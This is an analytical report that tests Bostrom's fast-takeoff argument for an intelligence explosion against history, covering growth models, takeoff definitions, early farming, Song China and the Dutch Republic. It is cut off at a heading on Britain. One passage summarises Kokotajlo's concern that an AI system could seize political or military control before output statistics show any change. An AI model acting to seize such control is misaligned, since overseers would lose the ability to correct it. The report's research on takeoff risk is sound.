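# How often explosive change has followed favourable conditions, and what that implies for AI takeoff

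## The question and how history can test it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI, each generation does so better than the last, and machine ability far exceeds human ability as a result. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. The best-known analysis of how fast this might happen is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that once a machine reaches roughly human level, more effort will go into improving it while the difficulty of improving it may well fall, and that together these changes make rapid improvement likely.

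Neither condition is unique to AI. Farmers, manufacturers, reforming governments and engineers have at various times had reason to expect that effort would increase and that each unit of it would produce more progress than before. Bostrom's two conditions would be strong evidence for a fast ascent on their own if explosive change nearly always followed them, but if it seldom did, the argument has to rest on something specific to AI.

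### Bostrom's model

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. It begins when a machine matches the intellectual ability of a representative human adult who has access to the information sources and tools of a developed country. Later the machine matches the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, and the takeoff ends at a level vastly above that. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to try out policies, train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so people would depend on whatever they had prepared beforehand. The length of the takeoff is separate from its date, so someone can expect human-level AI to arrive very late and still expect a fast takeoff.

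To analyse the speed, Bostrom wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of well-directed effort that people or machines apply to improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, defined as the inverse of its responsiveness to that effort. Bostrom called the equation qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify its terms, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2017), a critique of the book, likewise notes that it has no units. An observer who sees only the rate of improvement can attribute slow improvement to either little effort or great difficulty, and the equation holds either way. History can therefore test only the claims about how the two terms will change.

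Bostrom expects the effort put into improving an AI system to rise in two phases. In the first, most of the work still comes from outside the system. A system that has just reached human level shows great promise, so researchers work harder, projects recruit more people, and spending on computing power rises. If the achievement takes the world by surprise, a small project could become the focus of intense work around the world. The second phase starts at what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from others'. After that, any gain in the system's ability also increases the effort applied to improving it.

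Bostrom's case for falling difficulty is a list of ways it could happen. A design might lack only one insight, and the machine would leap past human level as soon as somebody found it. A general reasoning component might improve unnoticed while a system's specialised components still outperform it, and then overtake them. A machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at computer speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks. A project with working software can also buy more computers. In the short run, twice the money buys about twice the machines, and the world may already hold enough of them to run vast numbers of copies of the software, which he calls a hardware overhang.

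He found that some kinds of improvement are difficult. Better diet now brings steeply diminishing returns to intelligence, and a vast amount of work on making organisations more efficient yields perhaps a couple of percent a year. He did not claim to know how the difficulty of improving AI changes near human level. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely, but that nobody can exclude a slow one.

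### How much feedback it takes

Whether growth after the crossover is explosive depends on how recalcitrance changes as the machine gets better. Suppose that the machine supplies all the effort itself, so that optimisation power is equal to its intelligence, I. One equation then covers a wide range of cases:

dI/dt = k · I^a

The left side is the rate of change of intelligence, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and a is an exponent. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, related the exponent to Bostrom's term "recalcitrance". Recalcitrance is constant if a equals 1, rises with intelligence if a is below 1, and falls as intelligence rises if a is above 1. Dividing both sides by I gives the percentage growth rate, k · I^(a−1). As I grows, this rate falls if a is below 1, stays constant if a equals 1, and rises if a is above 1.

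If I = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 per year, growth begins at 10% a year in every case. With a = 1/2, the solution is I = (1 + 0.05t)², where t is in years. The machine keeps improving without limit, but after 20 years I has reached 4 and is growing at only 5% a year. With a = 1, the solution is the exponential I = e^(0.1t), which doubles every 6.9 years. With a = 2, it is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which passes every finite level before year 10.

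| Exponent | Recalcitrance | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Course of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2 | rises | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | slows in percentage terms |
| a = 1 | constant | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | exponential |
| a = 2 | falls | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | infinite at year 10 |

An illustration by Bostrom moves from the middle row towards the bottom one. At first, outside researchers apply constant effort, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the machine's ability, and ability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the machine contributes as much effort to its own improvement as the researchers do. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Ability has grown about a thousandfold shortly before 18 months after the crossover, and at 18 months it becomes infinite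 in the formula.

Benthall considered the opposite case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The two then cancel, and the machine improves by a roughly constant amount per year, so there is no explosion. The mathematics is sound, but Benthall is wrong that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom discusses diminishing returns once the easy improvements are gone, and claims only that a moderate rise in recalcitrance would not prevent a fast takeoff if effort grew quickly enough.

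No real quantity reaches infinity, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a reason to expect growth to fall short well before that. A machine has to design, build and train a successor before the successor can start work. If each such loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but can never reach infinity by a set date, however large the gain per loop. Reaching infinity would require the loop time to shrink towards zero, and quickly. In a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double computing speed. Running twice as fast, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so that speed reaches infinity after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real loops can keep shortening without end. He finds it plausible that growth would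 instead be exponential at human speed, then accelerate, then settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and finally plateau.

Historical data could show a lasting step up from one growth rate to a far higher one, but not a vertical asymptote. Ord adds that observations over a limited range cannot establish whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at levels nobody has yet reached.

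"Explosion" also has a second sense in this literature. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) sorted positions by the return on each unit of thinking that a machine reinvests in thinking better, by analogy with neutrons in a nuclear pile. A return below one gives what he calls a fizzle. A return slightly above one gives a combustion, comparable to the steady exponential growth of the world economy, and a return far above one gives an explosion. A constant return above one produces exponential growth, so a process can be explosive in this sense even if its growth rate never rises. Historical cases need a definition that covers both senses, such as a large change in the growth rate.

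### The premise that history can test

Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, broke the chapter's argument into ten steps. Some are premises that she supplied because the argument seemed to need them. In paraphrase:

1. Growth in intelligence is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, by definition.
2. The recalcitrance of AI research will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
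3. The optimisation power that goes into AI research will increase after that point.
4. The ratio of the two will stay about as high for a while before the crossover.
5. A high ratio before the crossover produces explosive growth, or else the crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI reaches the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, optimisation power climbs ever faster along with the AI's own capacity.
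8. Recalcitrance does not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. So AI at the crossover becomes superintelligent within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI probably becomes superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace thought the argument failed and named step 5 as its most controversial point. It is also the step that history can test. Steps 2, 3 and 8 are forecasts about AI research, and step 7 describes a machine that does most of the work on itself. The first half of step 5 is a general claim that growth explodes when effort is plentiful and difficulty is low, even before the thing being improved can do most of the improving. This claim isn't specific to machines, so any period in which effort rose and difficulty fell can be evidence for or against it.

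Grace objected that people constantly put more effort into projects, and those projects do not go on to rival the rest of the world in producing their own inputs. Bostrom gave no figure for how much effort would rise or where the crossover lies, and Grace held that one of the two would have to be unusual for his conclusion to follow. Without such figures, she could not use the argument to tell AI apart from other technologies. As for low difficulty, she expected developers to have used up spare hardware and unread text on the way to human level, and she pointed out that a project can make each of these gains only once. A commenter under her post similarly objected that a missing insight seldom completes a design on a large scale, and that one could predict such an insight for any project. Grace found the chapter's case for a fast takeoff insufficient but did not rule one out.

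One of her examples shows how far an ordinary organisation is from the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its labour, and its next round of improvements comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to notice. For it to matter, Google would have to supply most of what its own staff need to work.

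She also ran a small test on renewable energy. Public funding in developed countries rose steeply around the start of the 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, and she compared it with several measures of technical progress. She found surprisingly little relation between them, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. This is weak evidence, because she tested only one technology, chose it for convenience and did not examine it further. But she was right to identify a surge in effort first and then look at what followed.

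### Why the quiet periods count

The closest historical parallels to a takeoff that Bostrom could find were the Agricultural Revolution, which took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution, which took decades to centuries. He wrote that the base rate is zero for a change of such size at the speed of a fast or moderate takeoff. He then argued from the mechanism of a takeoff instead of from history.

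His count of zero covers all of history, and for most of that time nobody had reason to expect an explosion. The lack of explosions in those years is little evidence about a time when the reasons seem good. A more useful base rate is the share of favourable periods that were followed by an explosive transition. A period is favourable if observers at the time had grounds to think that effort was rising and difficulty falling. The historical record is strong evidence against step 5 if such periods are common and most passed without an explosive transition, but it is no evidence either way if the approach to human-level AI is the first.

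Counting this way requires including the favourable periods that no explosion followed, and those are easy to miss. Suppose that history contains five known explosions and that favourable conditions came before every one of them. We still can't tell how likely an explosion is under favourable conditions until we know how many favourable periods there were. If there were 6, an explosion followed 83% of them. If there were 40, the share is 12.5%, and if there were 500, it is 1%. Social scientists call the mistake of studying only the successes "selection on the outcome".

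The words "at the time" are meant to exclude hindsight, a subtler form of the same bias. Once a country has industrialised, historians readily find coal, cheap capital and inventive artisans in its past, but they search less hard for promising signs in countries where growth stayed flat. A period therefore has to qualify on what people could have known then, before anyone looks at the result.

Yudkowsky would accept only part of this programme. He wanted each side to write down its assumed curve of returns on investment, so that historical observation could falsify some of the curves. But he wanted the curves to come from underlying mechanisms, not from analogies with supposedly similar events. One mechanism he had in mind is that an AI could reinvest its profits in a larger or faster brain, which humans who profited from farming or science could never do. If he is right, a low base rate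 is weaker evidence about the stages after the crossover than about the stage before it, where step 5 applies.

### What counts as explosive

This report uses two rules to decide whether a transition was explosive. Under the strict rule, the tracked quantity must double in n years before it has ever doubled in 4n years. An economy whose fastest doubling so far took 100 years meets the rule if it now doubles in 20 years, because it had never before doubled within 80. It fails if it doubles in 30, because it had already doubled within 120. The record must reach back at least 4n years before the new doubling, because a shorter one would satisfy the rule by default. The rule adapts a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for telling slow takeoffs from fast ones, which the research group AI Impacts applied to world output.

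The strict rule identifies abrupt breaks but can miss smooth acceleration, even when it is extreme. In the a = 2 example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so a doubling within 4n years is always complete before the n-year doubling begins. Growth of the form kI^a meets the rule only if a exceeds 3. Bostrom's own illustration does not meet it either, because the doubling time drops from 18 months to 7.5 and each later step at most halves it. Since the strict rule excludes the standard picture of an intelligence explosion, a second definition of explosive growth is needed alongside it.

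The loose rule requires the growth rate of the tracked quantity to rise at least fivefold and stay that high for three doublings. An economy meets it if growth rises from 0.3% to 1.5% a year and stays there for about 140 years, long enough for the economy to grow eightfold. If the change is sudden, the economy also meets the strict rule, because its doubling time falls from 231 years to 47. If growth picks up gradually, doublings of intermediate length come first and the economy meets only the loose rule. Bostrom's illustration meets the loose rule once the machine's effort is four times that of the outside researchers, provided three more doublings follow before it reaches a physical limit. Both thresholds are conventions with no theory behind them, and because the rule sets no deadline for the rise, a very gradual acceleration can meet it if it goes on long enough.

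Both rules depend on the choice of quantity. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved at a roughly constant pace on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Since the same facts can look linear or exponential, the quantity tracked has to be specified for each case.

### The coding and the choice of cases

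Each case has the same four entries. *Rising effort* records whether more people, money, computing power or attention were going into the tracked quantity, or were visibly about to. *Falling difficulty* records whether contemporaries had reason to think that a unit of effort would achieve more, for instance because of a new method, a removed barrier or a stock of ideas ready to copy. *Feedback* records whether the output became an input, as when more food supports more farmers, and how strongly. For most cases this entry is a judgement from historical accounts, but measurements exist for recent AI research. *Outcome* records which of the two rules, if any, the quantity went on to meet. The first two entries determine whether a period was favourable, and combining them with the outcome gives the base rate. The feedback entry allows a comparison between favourable periods with and without a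 strong feedback loop.

The cases start with farming and industry, the transitions that Bostrom named as the nearest parallels. This report compares industrial Britain with Song China and the Dutch Republic because they also had promising conditions, and compares nuclear fission with fusion for the same reason. It also includes national economies after reform, long-run technology trends, and computing and AI before large language models, because these widen the range of cases and offer better quantitative data than the older ones.

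The cases were chosen by judgement rather than sampled at random, because no complete list of favourable periods exists. Famous successes are easier to find than forgotten disappointments, which pushes the measured base rate up. A loose definition of favourable conditions pushes it down by including weak candidates. The cases are also not independent, since techniques, capital and people moved between them, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent cases would.

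## Farming after the last ice age

The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and the warm period that followed, the Holocene, continues today. Until then, people everywhere had lived by hunting and gathering. Over the next several thousand years, groups in about ten parts of the world independently began to farm, and farming eventually replaced hunting and gathering in most places. Humans did not cause the change in climate, so this is a fairly clean case of an outside change making farming easier. An earlier warm period is close to a control, because archaeologists have found no farming from that time.

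### How the climate lowered the difficulty

The best-known argument that climate held farming back comes from *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001). The paper proposed that nobody could have farmed during the last ice age, at the end of the Pleistocene epoch, and that in the Holocene, the epoch that followed, almost everybody eventually had to. Its proposed mechanism has four parts.

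The ice-age climate was unstable. Ice cores from Greenland show abrupt warmings and coolings, some lasting only a decade or two and others many centuries. Sediments off California indicate that water temperatures there swung by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Even now, bad weather destroys roughly 10% of a country's crops. If ice-age weather at lower latitudes was more variable than today's by as much as it was in Greenland, farmers would have suffered crippling losses in most years. Stored grain can carry a village through a winter but not through a run of failed harvests. Hunter-gatherers coped by eating whichever plants did well, so they had no reason to specialise in one or two promising species.

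Low carbon dioxide also held plants back. The air contained about 190 parts per million during the last ice age and about 250 at the start of the Holocene, and plants grow faster as the concentration rises within that range. Ice-age plants had more pores in their leaves to take in the scarce gas, so they lost more water in a world that was already dry.

The instability was a bigger obstacle because learning to live mainly on plants is slow. People have to know how to remove toxins, which foods can replace the protein in meat, and how to reorganise the working year, and each of these discoveries builds on others. In the Near East, one of the fastest cases, the move from fairly casual gathering to settled farming villages took about 4,000 years. The ice-age climate shifted much faster than that, and plants changed their ranges each time, so skills suited to one set of plants lost their value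 before anyone could build on them.

The last part is competition between groups. Farming feeds more people on the same land than foraging does, so farmers come to outnumber their foraging neighbours. They can then buy their neighbours' land, persuade them to farm, or drive them out. They also hunt the game that their neighbours need. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet because groups seldom return to foraging. They know of a few reversals, including one in southern Sweden between 2,400 and 1,800 years ago.

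The calmer and richer climate lowered what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, because an hour spent on plants now produced more food and more knowledge that stayed useful. Competition then led people to use the extra food to support more effort.

A cold spell called the Younger Dryas provides a partial test. From about 14,500 years ago, the climate in the Levant was nearly as warm and stable as it is now, and the Natufian people there lived in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. When the cold and instability returned about 12,900 years ago, they went back to a mobile life. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so Richerson and colleagues attribute the retreat to the instability. Other archaeologists think the hardship instead drove the Natufians to plant their first crops. However, the last ice age contained about 15 similar cold spells, and none of the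 others led to farming. Richerson and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether drought, low carbon dioxide or instability mattered most.

### Where and when farming began

Richerson and colleagues counted seven well-understood centres where people domesticated plants independently: the Near East, North China, South China, sub-Saharan Africa, the south-central Andes, central Mexico and eastern North America. They listed highland New Guinea and Amazonia as disputed. They judged the seven to be independent because each started with its own plants and had no farming neighbours at the time. Later counts are higher, with at least eleven centres in *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, and a dozen in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*. The list is not final, because plant remains now suggest that people also domesticated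 crops such as t'ef and finger millet in the Ethiopian highlands, according to *Unravelling domestication*.

| Region | Approximate date of early farming | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | 12,000–11,000 years ago (domestic cereals) | independent |
| North China | before 8,500 years ago, perhaps by 10,600 | independent |
| Mexico | 10,000 years ago (squash), 9,000 (maize) | independent |
| Eastern North America | 6,000–5,000 years ago | independent |
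| Atlantic Europe | 6,000 years ago | spread from the Near East |
| Southwestern United States | 4,000 years ago | maize from Mexico |
| Japan | 2,500 years ago (rice) | spread from the mainland |
| California and Australia | none before European conquest | – |

These dates reflect the earliest evidence found so far, and some have been revised. Richerson and colleagues dated maize to about 6,200 years ago, but *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* dates it to about 9,000 years ago, based on starch grains and microscopic plant remains. A farming economy could also develop long after the first crop. People in Mexico grew squash for some 4,000 years before maize and beans began to turn them into full-time farmers.

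The better climate made farming possible over a wide area, but most of that area took it up late or not at all. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages by 11,000 years ago, ate many plants and made large amounts of pottery, but the first clear signs of domesticated plants there are only about 3,000 years old. California resembles the Near East ecologically in many ways. Maize growers in the neighbouring Southwest irrigated their fields with methods that later worked in California with modest changes, yet the Californians went on gathering acorns. Richerson and colleagues list possible reasons for such delays, including a lack of wild plants that respond quickly to selection, smaller landmasses with fewer neighbours to learn from, and social customs that were slow to change.

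### The warm period without farming

An earlier warm period, the Last Interglacial, lasted from about 129,000 to 116,000 years ago, slightly longer than the Holocene has lasted so far. *Homo sapiens* already existed, so if a warm climate were enough to bring about farming, people should have had time to develop it then. There are four main explanations for why they apparently did not.

One is that there were too few people. Many archaeologists have thought that population built up slowly until food shortages forced people to farm. Richerson and colleagues tested the timing of this idea with the logistic equation:

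dN/dt = r · N · (1 − N/K)

N is the population, K is the number of people the land can feed, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. If a population starts at 1% of K and r is 1% a year, it reaches 99% of K in about 920 years. Even 10,000 people spreading across the Old World would fill it in about 1,400 years. People in the earlier warm period therefore had plenty of time to run short of food.

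Their calculation does not rule out a second way in which population size could matter. A small population has fewer inventors, which some economists use to explain the slow progress before farming. Nobody can test this well for such a remote period. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, a review of human evolution, describes much of what researchers believe about Pleistocene populations as "rather speculative". The evidence is better for eastern North America, where *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* found that the population grew for about 1,000 years before people first domesticated plants. This counts against Richerson and colleagues, who did not expect a systematic build-up of population pressure before major innovations. But the finding concerns only when domestication began in one region, and the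 earlier warm period was long enough for many such build-ups.

Culture is a more promising explanation. Richerson and colleagues describe the people of the Last Interglacial as behaviourally archaic and doubt that they had the mental capacity or the culture to develop farming. The Conversation's *How the extinction of ice age mammals may have forced us to invent civilisation* disputes the claim about mental capacity, because all living human groups have similar intelligence, which suggests that it evolved before they separated around 300,000 years ago. The article concludes that early people either did not need to farm or could not do so where they lived. Its title offers the loss of large game as a possible reason this changed.

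Even if people in the Last Interglacial were equally intelligent, they could have lacked the tools and knowledge that farming builds on. The basic technology for processing plants existed at least 10,000 years before the Holocene began, but archaeologists have found no sign of a comparable toolkit from that earlier period. A group that had to develop this technology first would have needed much longer than the Natufians, who inherited it.

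The evidence on climate stability is contradictory. An Antarctic ice core shows a short peak of warmth in each of the four interglacials before the Holocene, but a long plateau in the Holocene. One Greenland core suggests that the Last Interglacial was unstable, but a second core from nearby does not match it. Other records indicate a stable climate from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. If those are right, people had about 10,000 stable years, which in the Holocene was enough for either farming or intensive gathering to develop everywhere except the coldest places. Low carbon dioxide cannot explain the absence of farming in the Last Interglacial, because the level was higher than in the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years.

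The remaining possibility is that people did farm and the evidence has disappeared. Small experiments could easily have left no trace. Even in New Guinea and Amazonia, where the remains are far younger, archaeologists struggle to find sites, and in the Near East new finds keep moving the earliest known cultivation further back. Archaeologists would probably have found signs of a lasting transition, though, because Holocene farmers spread across continents, and even in the slowest regions people left plenty of evidence of more intensive food gathering within 10,000 years.

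The most plausible of these explanations is that people had not yet accumulated the necessary tools and knowledge, perhaps combined with a less stable climate. If so, the warmth of the Last Interglacial removed only one of the obstacles to farming. Any forecast based on falling difficulty has the same problem, because an observer can see one obstacle removed without knowing how many others remain.

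### Measuring the transition by world output

The strict rule adapts a proposal by Christiano, who defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. Even a slow takeoff would involve rapid growth, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a year without first doubling over a four-year period. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

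A commenter under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently Christiano himself, later raised the figure to 40–50% and used a simple model to show where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies. In the model, AI can replace people completely, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the preceding four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output. Together with ordinary human growth, this slightly more than doubled the total, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output grew any faster, the takeoff would be fast.

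AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found only two breaks of this kind in estimates of world output since prehistory, both after farming began. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. A break most likely also occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when output doubled in 6,000 years. The series contains no earlier doubling within 24,000 years, and at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because growth had already sped up in smaller steps.

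The transition also meets the loose rule on these figures. A doubling time of 45,000 years means growth of about 0.0015% a year. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC the rate was about 0.012%, or 7.5 times as high, and in the following millennium it was about 0.07%. By common estimates, world population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 14 million in 3000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC, which is more than three doublings, and growth did not fall back to its old level in that time.

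But these numbers are very weak evidence. AI Impacts took them from Wikipedia, which drew mostly on estimates that the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998. His figures for the earliest dates are essentially guesses at population multiplied by a nearly constant income per person, so they are not independent evidence that output and population rose together. Any error in the population figure for 10,000 BC also directly changes the size of the break.

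The early estimates are also so far apart that they could miss a fast doubling. In the calculations by Richerson and colleagues, a population far below what the land could feed would double within about a century. If an ice-age cold spell halved the number of people and they recovered within a few hundred years, world output also doubled within a few hundred years. A single such recovery would disprove the claim that output had never doubled so fast before, and both exceptions would disappear. AI Impacts could reasonably exclude recoveries from disasters, but then the result depends on a judgement about which doublings count. Christiano also doubts the figures and expects later revisions to show a milder acceleration.

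Archaeological evidence also suggests a more gradual start. According to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, early farming populations in the Fertile Crescent, the part of the Near East where farming began, grew about as fast as hunter-gatherer populations in western North America. Farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect until the middle of the Holocene, several thousand years after the first crops. This is compatible with the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, but it casts doubt on a sharp break when farming began.

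### Whether output is the right measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author for the AI Impacts search, has argued that output is the wrong way to measure a takeoff. He thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a catastrophe, matters most for AI risk. Output grows only after companies have turned new abilities into products, built factories and persuaded customers to buy. Before then, an AI system might gain political or military control, or a government might keep the best systems for itself. In either case, the decisive change would come before it appeared in economic statistics. He also thinks output could grow gradually while control passes to an AI quickly. He would instead judge the speed of a takeoff by signs such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether many groups have comparable systems.

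Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still roughly on its old trend. Christiano replied that growth in the leading countries was already fast by then, and Kokotajlo agreed that those countries' output is a better measure than the world's.

The spread of farming supports his objection. Farmers had reached the Atlantic coast of Europe by about 4000 BC, just as the fastest early doubling of world output began. By then, hunter-gatherers across most of the continent had lost their land or changed their way of life. Someone who watched only world output would not have noticed the acceleration until the outcome in Europe was largely settled. Output is still useful for comparing farming with later cases, because it can be estimated for all of them and the strict rule requires a number.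 But even if farming had failed to meet the rule, it could still have changed a great deal.

### Coding

- *Rising effort:* yes, with moderate confidence. People made many more stone tools for processing plants after about 15,000 years ago, and some settled beside their food supply.
- *Falling difficulty:* yes. The climate became warmer, wetter and much more stable, and plants had more carbon dioxide.
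- *Feedback:* strong but slow. More food supported more people, who worked more land and displaced their neighbours over thousands of years.
- *Outcome:* explosive under both rules for the world as a whole, with low confidence in the figures.

The period counts as favourable only with some leniency, because people at the time left no record of what they expected. A villager in the Levant could have noticed that wild cereals had become reliable and that people were putting more work into them, but could not have known how unusually stable the climate was. Classifying the period as favourable relies partly on modern climate science, so it does not fully exclude hindsight.

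The result also depends on what counts as one case. Richerson and colleagues list 14 regions: the seven accepted centres, the two disputed ones, three that acquired farming from elsewhere, and two that had no farming before European conquest. No output series exist for regions this early, so the only outcome that can be counted is whether people developed farming independently. For warm periods, the table uses the four listed in The Conversation, which began roughly 325,000, 200,000, 125,000 and 11,700 years ago.

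| Unit | Outcome counted | Cases | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | independent farming at any time | 14 | 7–9 | 50–64% |
| Region | independent farming within about 1,000 years of the Holocene's start | 14 | 2–3 | 14–21% |
| Warm period, last two | farming | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Warm period, last four | farming | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Whole species, Holocene only | explosive growth in output | 1 | 1 | 100% |

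The regional shares are too high, because they include only three of the many regions that acquired farming from elsewhere. Some of those regions might have developed farming themselves if farmers had not arrived first. The regions are also not independent trials, because they all experienced the same change in climate.

The Last Interglacial was warm, but it probably should not count as a favourable period for farming, because there is no sign that people were putting more effort into plants. The evidence for this is the same absence of tools that suggests nobody farmed, so leaving the period out comes close to excluding it because of its outcome. The main count therefore includes farming as one favourable period followed by one explosive transition, and a stricter count adds the Last Interglacial as a favourable period with no transition.

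## Song China, the Dutch Republic and industrial Britain

Britain became the first country to industrialise, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Other economies had earlier grown richer and more inventive without industrialising. Two of the best known are China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) and the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century. Both had features that historians cite to explain Britain's success, so they offer a test of how reliably an observer could have used those features to predict industrialisation.

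### Bursts of growth that ended

Jack Goldstone, a historical sociologist, called such episodes "efflorescences" in a 2002 article in the Journal of World History. In an efflorescence, population, living standards and towns grow together for a sustained period while technology improves. He counts medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China (1644–1911) among them. Goldstone argued that economic historians were wrong to treat premodern and non-Western economies as nearly stagnant apart from occasional crises. Many of these economies had grown impressively, but none of the efflorescences led to an industrial society.

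His examples count as favourable periods without explosive change only if living standards rose, and newer data cast doubt on that for Qing China. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018) estimated farm output from cultivated area and grain yields, added industry and services, and divided the total by population. Between 1690 and 1840, Chinese output grew by 0.36% a year and population by 0.70%, so output per head fell by about a third of a percent a year. Qing rulers would have regarded the period as a success because the state gained territory and people, but these figures suggest that living standards fell during this efflorescence.

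The estimates of income per head are in 1990 international dollars, which correct for differences in prices between countries and over time. Bare subsistence is about $400 a year.

### Song China

People in Song China had good grounds for optimism. They had printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. In the 1020s the government began to issue paper money, which was far easier to carry than strings of coins. Farmers took up high-yielding champa rice, and the average rice harvest per acre rose by about 18%. The population grew by 0.87% a year, and the iron and copper industries boomed.

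Historians disagree about the size of the iron boom. In the 1960s Robert Hartwell claimed that China produced as much as 150,000 tons in 1078. He seems often to have multiplied the government's quota by ten, assuming that the quota was a tenth of output. Liu Sen instead added up the iron that the government bought or turned into coins and got about 13,500 tons. Liu's method could miss iron that smiths sold directly to farmers and builders, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. But later researchers agree that Hartwell's estimate was much too high, and Broadberry and colleagues use Liu's.

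The dispute over iron output makes little difference to estimates of the whole economy. Iron was only about 0.2% of Song output, judging by how little the total changes when the iron figure does, so even Hartwell's number would raise the total by only about 2%. A large iron industry would not have amounted to industrialisation either. In *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, a review of a book by the historian Peer Vries, Goldstone (2015) argues that historians of Britain have to explain why income per head kept growing faster as people adopted innovations in energy, materials, transport, industry and government, rather than why iron and cotton output rose.

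Income per head did not keep growing in Song China. Total output more than tripled between 980 and 1120, growing by 0.87% a year, but population grew just as fast. Income per head rose from $840 in 980 to $997 in 1020, then fell back to $833 by 1120. As the population grew, each person had less land, and Champa rice only partly offset this. Even the temporary 19% gain is uncertain, because farmland area is the weakest part of the Song data and a typical error in it would change estimated total output by almost 14%.

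Income per head had already fallen back to its starting level by the time invaders overran the dynasty's northern lands in 1127, so the invasion does not explain the end of the boom. The historian Mark Elvin proposed that China was in a "high-level equilibrium trap", in which traditional methods worked so well and labour was so cheap that machines offered little gain. Karl Wittfogel argued that large irrigation works made farming productive but also supported a bureaucracy that stifled later development. In both explanations, a strength became an obstacle. An official in 1050 could have seen the productive farms and the capable bureaucracy, and would probably have counted both as reasons to expect more growth.

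### The Dutch Republic

Dutch growth was faster and the gains lasted. Income per head was $674 in 1348, $1,141 in 1500 and $1,825 in 1600, when the Dutch were about 70% richer than the British. Income per head grew by about 1% a year between 1570 and 1600.

The republic also had many of the advantages that historians later credited to Britain. Investors could trade shares in the Dutch East India Company from 1602, Amsterdam opened a public exchange bank in 1609, and merchants and the state could borrow at low interest. Peat was a cheap fuel, and boats carried it along canals to breweries, brickworks and other industries that needed heat. Windmills sawed timber and drained fields. Wages were high, which gave employers a reason to save labour.

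Then growth almost stopped. Income per head was $1,671 in 1650, $1,849 in 1700 and $1,974 in 1800, only 8% above its 1600 level. Historians have blamed the loss of the most accessible peat, heavy taxes, and the wars and tariffs of larger neighbours. A fuel shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because Dutch towns could import coal from Britain.

The Dutch were still richer than the British shortly before Britain overtook them. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith judged Holland to be richer than England in proportion to its land and people. Modern estimates for 1750 roughly match his judgment, at $1,877 per person for the Dutch and $1,710 for the British. But the Dutch economy had already stopped growing, so anyone who used wealth to predict which country would grow fastest would have picked the wrong one.

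### Britain's gradual rise

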